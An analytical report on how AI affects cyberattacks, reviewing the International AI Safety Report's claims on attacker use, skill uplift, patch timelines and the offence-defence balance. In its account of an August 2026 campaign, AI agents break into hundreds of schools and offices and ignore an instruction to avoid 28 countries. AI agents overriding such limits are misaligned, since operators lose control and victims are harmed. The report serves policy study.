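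The effect of human defenders is the other large unknown. Nobody was trying to detect and stop the attack in Zero Energy or in the networks that Singer and colleagues built. In a real organisation with a security team, an attack that runs for more than five hours leaves time for someone to notice. GPT-6 Astra was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection in Irregular's evaluation. But many organisations have no security team, and the results on undefended networks are more relevant to them.

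## What did the report say about real attackers and the time left to patch?

The International AI Safety Report expressed more confidence with each edition that real attackers use AI, and the evidence supports this. In October 2025 it also claimed that AI had cut the time left to patch a newly disclosed flaw to days, but the source it cited did not go that far. The 2026 edition did not repeat that claim, and it declined to conclude that AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall.

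### How anyone knows that attackers use AI

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report said that state-sponsored groups were "actively exploring" AI to survey the systems they wanted to attack. In a ransomware attack, people usually do this work by hand and find a way in before releasing self-spreading malware. The claim about state-sponsored groups rested on two 2024 reports, one from Microsoft and one from OpenAI. The word "exploring" left open whether AI had helped any of these groups break in.

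In October 2025, the First Key Update said that criminals as well as states were "actively using" AI in cyberattacks. It attributed this claim to AI companies, citing reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its only source on criminals from outside those companies was Europol, whose finding about malicious language models came from a 2024 assessment and so could not show a change during 2025.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence that attackers use AI "strong". They acknowledged that they had again drawn on AI companies' own security analyses. They added that underground markets now sell ready-made AI hacking tools and AI-generated ransomware, citing two more company reports, from Anthropic and Google.

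The edition's table of cyber threats relies on industry just as heavily. Two of its four rows, on the theft of data and passwords and on the development of new attacks, fall within the cyber section's scope. All eight sources quoted in those rows have the asterisk that marks AI companies, though five are security firms such as CrowdStrike and Check Point. The table's three sources without an asterisk, including the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, appear only in the rows on phishing and influence operations.

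AI developers can usually see what someone asked their models to do, but may never learn whether an attack followed. Security firms, which can examine the damage on a customer's computers, often have to infer whether AI wrote the code. Anthropic could therefore report that one attacker had "relied heavily" on its model Claude to build malware, while CrowdStrike described a data-destroying script used by a ransomware group as only "likely" to be AI-written.

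Some malware shows clearer signs of AI use. Google found a program that gets new code from an AI service while running, to help it evade antivirus software. Bengio and colleagues describe such malware as experimental. The AI provider can disable it by suspending the attacker's account, and current models are too large to hide inside the malware itself.

It is fair to call the evidence that attackers use AI "strong", because several competing companies have described similar misuse of their own products. But their reports don't reliably show how many attackers use AI. Each company can count only the misuse it detects among its own users, and that count may rise because the company has started looking harder.

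A campaign in August 2026 shows what such reports can miss. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes how one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. Two flaws in the program had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote exploits for both and broke into their first victim within four hours of starting. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise, a security company, counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents also ignored an instruction to stay out of 28 countries. They ran on a cheap open-weight model, so the American companies whose reports the 2026 edition cites would not have seen the campaign on their own services.

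### Does AI lower the skill an attacker needs?

The interim report, both full editions and the First Key Update all describe AI as lowering the barrier to cyberattacks. If a beginner can get AI to explain an error message or write a missing piece of code, more people can attempt attacks that used to require training.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said that AI reduced the knowledge needed for individual steps of an attack, but that reading public information faster did not make people experts. Experts still had to supply "significant domain-specific knowledge" to make AI effective at exploiting vulnerabilities.

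He supported that qualification by citing DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and Project Naptime, the Google project that became Big Sleep. In both, experts were building AI systems to find and exploit flaws. The references therefore show how much knowledge it takes to build such a system. Using one may take far less, because a criminal with much less knowledge can buy a tool once an expert has built it.

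The 2026 edition reports that such sales are happening. It neither repeats nor withdraws the January 2025 qualification. In the closest passage, people still set the strategy and step in when AI makes mistakes, but this is mainly about who does the work rather than how much they need to know. According to the threat table, some attackers "would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI systems", which suggests that AI has brought in new people. But according to the same table, it is unclear whether AI has enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own skill.

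The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published a more detailed forecast in January 2024. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* estimated how much AI would improve different attackers' abilities over the next two years. It called this improvement "uplift" and rated it, from lowest to highest, as minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift or significant uplift.

| Task | Novices | Organised criminals and capable states | Most capable states |
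|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying targets | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Phishing and stealing passwords | Significant uplift, from a low base | Uplift | Uplift |
| Making malware and exploits | Moderate uplift, from a low base | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Moving through a network | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

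Novices start "from a low base", so they can improve more than experts and still be far behind. The forecast is less clear about malware and exploits. The table lists a moderate gain for novices, but in the text, any limited gain in this area is expected to go to attackers who are already capable.

The NCSC used the same phrase in its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools as a service, which would help novices with opportunistic information gathering and disruptive attacks. It expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations.

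The finding of "no uplift" for moving through a network now looks the most dated. In 2026 several models completed attacks on simulated company networks without human help, though at least some of them ran without the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. A novice with access to such a model would need much less of the knowledge that Bengio considered essential in January 2025.

### The time left to patch

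While the hospital's staff test and install a newly published patch for their web server, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software, see what changed and work out how to exploit unpatched servers. AI can speed up the attacker's work. Ezra and Zhang cite Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who wrote that AI lowers the cost of building an exploit from such a comparison or from a published warning about a flaw.

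The First Key Update described AI's success at finding and patching flaws, ending with the 77% figure from DARPA's competition. It then said that "as a result" the time to address vulnerabilities after disclosure "has now shrunk to days in some cases" and would probably shrink further as AI advanced. It cited the NCSC's May 2025 assessment for both statements.

The NCSC's assessment supports only part of this. It said that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation "has shrunk to days", and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further. It didn't say why the gap had already shrunk, and it linked AI only to the future shortening. The First Key Update's wording doesn't fit the dates either, because the final of DARPA's competition took place three months after the NCSC described the shorter window. The First Key Update was more cautious than the NCSC about the forecast,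 replacing "almost certainly" with "likely".

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment makes AI an even less likely explanation for the early part of the change. The NCSC considered the time between a patch's release and attacks on unpatched software to be "already reducing", and expected AI to shorten it further by helping attackers find vulnerable devices faster.

In 2018, attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities an average of 63 days after a patch, according to measurements by Google's security researchers reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024, exploitation began one day before the patch, and in 2025 an estimated seven days before. So 64 days of the 70-day decline had happened by 2024. According to the interim report in May of that year, AI could do little more than basic hacking tasks, so AI can hardly have caused most of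 the decline.

A negative average means that some attackers exploited flaws before a patch existed, when even a diligent hospital had nothing to install. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets the figure as showing that this is "routinely occurring", but the average alone cannot show how often it happens. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be minus seven days, even though the patch came first in nine cases out of ten.

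The 2026 edition doesn't say how many days defenders have to patch. Its threat table quotes Microsoft's observation that attackers are turning flaws into exploits more quickly, which leaves less time to release and install patches. The edition says AI appears to have contributed to this trend but was probably "secondary to other factors". That judgment is much better supported than the First Key Update's "as a result", but the 2026 edition doesn't mention the difference.

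Newer figures suggest that the pressure has continued to grow:

- Rapid7 (2026), a security company, confirmed that attackers had exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The typical time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws also fell, although that partly depends on how quickly officials update the list.
- In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, according to Rapid7 data reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. This is a share of the flaws that attackers used, not of all the flaws that became public.

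These figures can't be combined into a single trend because they use different start and end points. Google's average starts from the patch, while Rapid7's 71% figure starts from disclosure. The 71% figure is more useful for deciding how often to install patches, because it means a monthly schedule would be too late for most of the flaws that attackers exploit.

Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found one after he told them only roughly what it concerned. He could have exploited it well before the public patch. This threatens the usual open-source practice of keeping a flaw secret within a small group until the fix is ready, because a rumour may now be enough for attackers to find it. In October 2026, two critical flaws in the programming language PHP leaked before their patch was ready. Ezra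 and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure.

Defenders may also have more patches to install at once. In May 2026 the NCSC said that skilled attackers could now use AI to find hidden flaws much faster, according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026). The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a possible "patch wave", in which many fixes are released within a short period. Even if the time left to patch stayed the same, a hospital would find it harder to test ten urgent patches in that time than one.

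### Why it is hard to show that AI caused more attacks

Many measures of cyberattacks were rising when Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition. Its threat table cites an 87% increase in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations and a 92.7% increase in data stolen by ten major ransomware families. These figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI rather than better detection or other causes.

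In 2024 the NCSC had drawn a more direct conclusion, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers had used AI effectively. Bengio and colleagues were right not to rely on this test, which is weak because such increases could also come from more criminals, more valuable targets or more badly maintained software.

The apparent trend can also depend on the data. Verizon's 2026 review of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches found that exploiting vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, at 31% against 13%, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). But Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes exploits as "still" the most common. Google's Mandiant uses its own investigations of targeted attacks, so its cases may differ from Verizon's. Neither ranking shows whether AI wrote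 the exploits.

Bengio and colleagues considered it "very likely" that AI had contributed to phishing, because the task is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources describe attackers using it that way. This is reasonable evidence that AI played some part, but it does not show how large that part was, because the same criminals might have sent almost as many messages without AI.

Measuring AI's effect on attacks would require estimating what would have happened without it. Investigators would first need consistent records of attacks, including failed ones, and to know which attackers used AI and for which steps. AI developers and security firms could provide much of this information by matching suspicious accounts to break-ins.

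They could then compare groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not. Suppose each set of groups carried out 100 recorded attacks in one year. The next year, the groups with AI carried out 160 and the others 140. Better detection and other shared causes would explain about 40 of the extra attacks, leaving about 20 that AI might have caused. That estimate could still be too high if the more ambitious groups were also the first to adopt AI.

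If an AI developer closed the accounts of a group of attackers, and the group's attacks fell while those of similar groups continued, AI had probably been helping. If the group's attacks did not fall, AI might still have been helping, because the group might have switched to an open-weight model.

Experiments could measure how much AI helps beginners carry out cyberattacks, though not how many beginners would go on to commit crimes. Researchers could randomly give some beginners an AI model and others only the internet, then set both groups the same task on an isolated network. The 2026 edition describes comparisons of this kind for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks.

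The August 2026 campaign shows why even a well-documented case leaves the question open. The AI agents clearly did the work, and very quickly. But the flaws were already public, and other criminals might have reached some of the same schools a few days later. The measured effect on the number of attacks also depends on whether researchers count the campaign as one attack or as 395 break-ins.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published in September 2026, went further than the 2026 edition. It concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. That is plausible after the events of 2026, and the paper is a stronger basis for linking AI to the shrinking time left to patch than anything the First Key Update cited. However, faster exploitation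 does not by itself establish that more organisations suffer attacks or that the damage is worse.

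## Does AI help attackers or defenders more, and where do the experts disagree?

Every edition of the International AI Safety Report leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, but the reasons have changed. In May 2024, the report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate the sophisticated work that might favour attackers. In January 2025, it named conditions under which attackers would gain. In October 2025, it gave one argument for each side, and in February 2026 it added that the outcome depends partly on future choices about AI. There may be no single answer, because AI could protect a large software company well and still leave a school or a small hospital worse off.

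### When attackers would gain

In January 2025, Bengio wrote that AI would probably tip the balance towards attackers "only under specific conditions". He said attackers would gain if AI automated the tasks an attack needs but not the matching defences, or if adversaries could get the most advanced AI and some defenders could not.

In the hospital example, AI might let a thief write an exploit for the web server in an hour while the staff still needed two weeks to test and install the patch. AI would then have automated the attack but not the defence. Access would be unequal if the thief used the best available model and the hospital couldn't afford a security product built on it.

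Bengio gave several reasons to expect unequal access to AI-based defences, none of which apply to attackers. Small and medium-sized companies may be unable to pay for them. Hospitals have little money for security and run complicated mixtures of old systems, so they may adopt such defences slowly. Operators of electricity substations have to meet strict requirements before they can install anything new.

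He also pointed out that programmers can use AI to check new code before they release it, but this doesn't fix the programs people already run. Repairing those is slow, because a faulty change could interrupt a service that people depend on. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that continued to expose systems for weeks after a patch was available. He expected a transition period in which attackers could search old code with AI while defenders were still fixing it, an advantage that would shrink as defenders caught up.

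Bengio's argument about hardware is weaker. He wrote that an attacker can hide a threat inside a device, leaving the defender to look for something deliberately concealed. His example was Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities. But Stuxnet was software that manipulated industrial equipment. It shows that malware can cause physical damage, not that AI would help anyone hide flaws in hardware. Bengio acknowledged that there was no public evidence of attackers using AI to automate such threats against working systems, and that AI could also help chip designers find flaws before production.

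### One flaw against many steps

The October 2025 update argued more generally that an attacker may need only one critical flaw, while a defender has to find and patch all of them. But an attack usually takes several actions, and each one gives the defender a chance to notice it.

Both points are older than the current debate about AI. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine traditional arguments for each side, including these two, and considered how AI might change each one.

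A calculation shows how both points can be true. Suppose an attack takes eight steps, the defender has the same chance of stopping it at each step, and every attempt is independent of the others.

| Chance of stopping each step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 10 succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 16% | 82% |

With the weaker defence, a single attempt usually fails, but an attacker who tries ten times will probably get in. If AI lets the attacker try 100 times, success is almost certain. Doubling the chance of detection lowers the attacker's chance of success over those 100 attempts to 82%, about the same as with ten attempts against the weaker defence. The effect is large because detection improves at all eight steps.

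Real attempts are not independent. Lohn notes that each failure may reveal the attacker's methods or the computers behind the attack, which helps defenders block the next attempt. The table does not account for this disadvantage of making more attempts.

Some flaws also let an attacker skip most of the steps. Lohn's example is again Heartbleed, which let attackers read other users' private information directly from public websites, with few further defences to get past. In a one-step attack, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 40% only reduces the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 60%.

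Lohn later became more worried about the defenders' side of this argument. In December 2025, after Anthropic had disclosed the largely automated espionage campaign, he wrote an opinion piece for The National Interest. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his concern that adaptive attackers operating at scale could break down "defense in depth", the practice of protecting a system with several layers. The October update had cited Lohn for the point that every step of an attack is a chance to detect it, but his later warning came too late for the 2026 edition.

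### Where Lohn and Withers differ

The October update cited two sources for the view that it was unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more: Lohn's paper and Withers's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Neither predicts an overall winner, and the two are not entirely independent, since Withers thanks Lohn for his input.

Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, because it can watch a large network around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack spreads. Defenders can also pool what they learn, while attackers have to work in secret. He gives three reasons why this could reverse: the cost of running advanced AI, the automation of whole attacks, and AI's unreliability. He says he spends more space on this possibility than on its opposite because a reversal would matter so much, not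 necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

Lohn declines to weigh the arguments against each other, partly because "balance" can refer to what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how tempting it is to attack, or how much influence a country gains by threatening to. These can move in different directions. If attacks became easier, for example, an organisation might withdraw an online service that it could no longer protect. Successful attacks might not increase, but the public would have lost a useful service.

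Older automated security tools cost very little to run, but the most capable AI models are expensive and often do better the longer they run. Withers worries that defenders won't be able to afford to check everything they own, while attackers can search only a small part of it. If a thorough search cost $1,000 per system, a hospital with 300 systems would have to pay $300,000 to check them all, while an attacker who chose three would pay $3,000.

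Withers also reports that the price of a given level of AI ability had fallen at least tenfold each year since 2020. The hospital may be able to afford a search next year that is too expensive this year, but by then attackers may have a better model.

Lohn thinks defenders have an advantage in computing resources once an attacker is inside their network. A hospital, for example, can run as large a model as it can afford on its own computers. An intruder has to use the hospital's machines or send data to a model elsewhere, and either could expose the attack. Lohn accepts that this advantage does not help when attackers search open-source software for flaws on their own computers. His argument is compatible with Withers's because they mostly concern different stages of an attack.

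At 2026 costs, Withers's concern looks less serious for a single test. In one successful attack on the British government's hardest simulated network, an AI model used an estimated $50 of computing, and a hospital could afford to run the same kind of test on itself. But the concern looks more serious for a complete defence, because a successful test may reveal only one way in and the hospital has to close all of them.

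Withers and Lohn disagree more fundamentally about whether software will run out of flaws to find. Withers describes the number of vulnerabilities in sufficiently complex software as "effectively inexhaustible", at least while programmers keep writing software as they do now. Better AI would then keep finding more, and attackers would have a lasting advantage because they need only one. Lohn considers it possible that defenders using AI will find and fix most flaws, and design some systems that they can mathematically prove to be secure. In that more hopeful scenario, the advantage would go to whoever searches thoroughly first, and even a superhuman attacker might find little to use.

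Both authors also ask whether a strong AI system finds everything that a weaker one would. In Lohn's example, a defender's system finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and an attacker's weaker system finds only a thousand. If the thousand are all among the million, the attacker has no weaknesses left to exploit. But if both systems draw at random from a pool of ten million, about 900 of the attacker's thousand will still work.

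In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, even the best of the seven systems missed some official flaws that another system found. This gives some support to the worry that a weaker attacker can find a flaw that a stronger defender has missed. The evidence is imperfect because the systems differed in their engineering as well as their AI.

AI agents that attack without human direction might be harder to notice because they would need less contact with the attackers. Attackers usually stay in contact with the machines they have broken into, and this traffic can expose them. Withers gives the example of the Russian compromise of SolarWinds software, where identifying the attackers' communications was central to discovering how far the breach had spread. Lohn agrees that such agents could be useful against isolated networks, but points out that an agent hiding on a victim's computer would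 have little memory and computing power, so it might lose to a more capable defensive model running on better hardware.

Unreliable AI is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. If a defensive system wrongly shuts down part of a hospital's network, patients may suffer, whereas an attacker whose attempt fails can often try again. Withers adds that intruders could deliberately trick a defensive system into locking out the hospital's own staff, and that this danger grows as people give the system more authority.

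### Large and small defenders

Lohn thinks small organisations could gain a lot from AI. Most of them cannot hire the experts who configure a large company's defences. If expert-level AI became widely available, they could protect themselves about as well as the best-defended companies, and might be harder to break into because they have fewer systems to attack. Bengio expected small organisations to fall behind. The two views assume different things about whether these organisations will be able to get and use the AI.

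AI could also remove the protection that many organisations get from attackers' limited resources. Withers writes that these organisations' security often relies more on those limits than on strong defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar argument about "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to modernise. It cites Ablon and Bogart, who found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and that vulnerability researchers' skills stayed relevant for only about three years. Skilled attackers were therefore scarce. If AI can do their work, attackers will have time for targets that were previously not worth the effort.

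An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes the opposite situation for large organisations, whose large networks produce more data for defensive AI to analyse. The author expects the defenders' advantage from automation to grow with the importance of the target, so that AI makes the least difference when states attack well-funded organisations. The author therefore thinks AI is more likely to ease cyber conflict between states than to worsen it, though a state might take greater risks on a single dramatic strike as attacks become harder.

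Withers disagrees about conflict between states. Sophisticated cyber operations can take months to prepare, which makes them hard to coordinate with a military attack. He thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If AI removed most of that preparation, cyberattacks would become more useful in war, and events might move too fast for diplomats to contain. The 2026 tests on simulated networks don't settle this dispute, because no human defenders were trying to stop the attacks.

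Half of the known victims of the August 2026 campaign against a print-management program were schools, which fits the concern about poorly defended organisations. But schools were among the program's main users, so this one campaign cannot show that AI has shifted attacks in general towards smaller targets.

### What "uncertain" means

The editions use words such as "unclear" and "uncertain" when experts disagree, when evidence is missing, and when the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

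The clearest statement of disagreement is in the key findings of the January 2025 edition. Bengio wrote that some experts thought several emerging risks, including AI-enabled hacking, were "decades away", while others thought AI could lead to "societal-scale harm within the next few years". The passage covers several risks, so it doesn't show how many experts held either view about hacking. It also isn't directly about the offence-defence balance, because someone could expect serious attacks soon and still believe that defenders would gain more. For hacking, "decades away" now looks wrong, because within two years AI agents had broken into a real company and helped one person attack hundreds of organisations.

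To measure whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, researchers need to know how much it helps each, and the evidence about defenders is thin and mixed. Withers reports that Microsoft found its Security Copilot tool made security staff faster and more accurate. But CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found in a July 2024 pilot study that AI's extra help in detecting vulnerabilities was sometimes negligible, and that analysts could need substantial time to learn the tools. Both findings concern much weaker AI than defenders have now. More studies could reduce the uncertainty about how much AI helps defenders, even if experts kept disagreeing about the future.

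In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues called the balance between attackers and defenders "critical but dynamic" and wrote that it depended partly on decisions about access to models, research funding and standards for deploying AI. More studies could not remove the uncertainty that comes from these decisions. For example, there was no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which made it difficult for defenders to use them in critical sectors, while attackers had no such problem. A government or industry body could make these tools easier for defenders to use by agreeing on a standard.

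*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn's policy brief for CSET, also concludes that defenders can take steps to improve their odds. His longer paper identifies testing patches as one promising area. Writing a patch has historically taken much less time than getting everyone to install it, because an update can break other software, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. AI that could reliably tell the hospital whether a patch was safe for its own systems might therefore help more than AI that wrote the patch a few days sooner.

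### Why restricting harmful use is difficult

Developers could try to favour defenders by stopping AI from helping with attacks, but attackers and defenders can make the same request. The hospital's administrator might ask a model to show whether someone could exploit a flaw in the web server, and a thief who had found the server might ask in the same words. If the model refuses both, the administrator may not learn how urgent the problem is.

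Bengio and colleagues warned that refusing all requests related to cybersecurity would hamper defenders, and that broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology and weaken national security. In January 2025, Bengio had warned that a country that restricted research on offensive methods could fall behind others that did not, because countries need to study these methods to defend against them.

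Developers have therefore tried more selective measures. They close accounts they link to known attackers, and they use separate AI classifiers to look for distinctive patterns of misuse, such as requests for malware. Some have also limited certain products to vetted organisations. Vetting lets a developer learn who is making a request and why, which the request itself doesn't show. But a small organisation with a good reason to use the product may lack the time or contacts to get approval.

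None of these measures controls an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs offline.

### Who had the strongest AI in 2026

In 2026 developers restricted the release of their strongest cyber models, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra has safeguards that limit hacking. These restrictions are meant to prevent a situation Bengio had warned about, in which adversaries have the best AI and some defenders do not. In 2025 Withers had discussed a similar approach called phased release. Developers would first use a powerful tool to find flaws in the most critical software, then release the tool more widely after the software's makers had time to fix them.

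The head start is short. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. A year earlier, Withers had put the general gap between the US-led frontier and foreign and open-weight models at "mere months". If AI's cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, Epoch AI's gap means that the best closed models are about two and a half times as capable as open-weight ones. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI and the Institute measure capability differently.

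Claude Mythos Preview first completed an attack on an entire simulated company network in April 2026. If open-weight models stay about six to seven months behind the leading models, one should reach that level around October or November 2026, and one should match GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, in about March or April 2027. Once an open-weight model catches up, the developer of the original model could no longer keep comparable abilities away from attackers by restricting its own product.

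Six months is enough time to write many patches, since DARPA's finalists patched 43 flaws in less than a week. But six months may not be enough for every organisation to install the patches, and some flaws, especially in hardware, may have no simple patch. Lohn thinks defenders could struggle to keep up if AI finds many flaws of that kind.

Restricted access to the strongest AI also helps some defenders more than others. If the maker of a hospital's web server gets early access, the hospital benefits when it installs the resulting patch. But the maker cannot find mistakes in how the hospital has set up its network. To find those with the same AI, the hospital or a security firm working for it would need access too.

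Bengio's condition about access may also have been too narrow, because he wrote of "cutting-edge" AI. The person behind the August 2026 campaign used a cheap open-weight model to exploit flaws that had been public for four days. The model had to work faster than hundreds of schools and offices could protect themselves, but it did not have to be better than anything the defenders could get. This is closer to Bengio's other condition, because AI had automated the attack while the defence still depended on each organisation acting in time.
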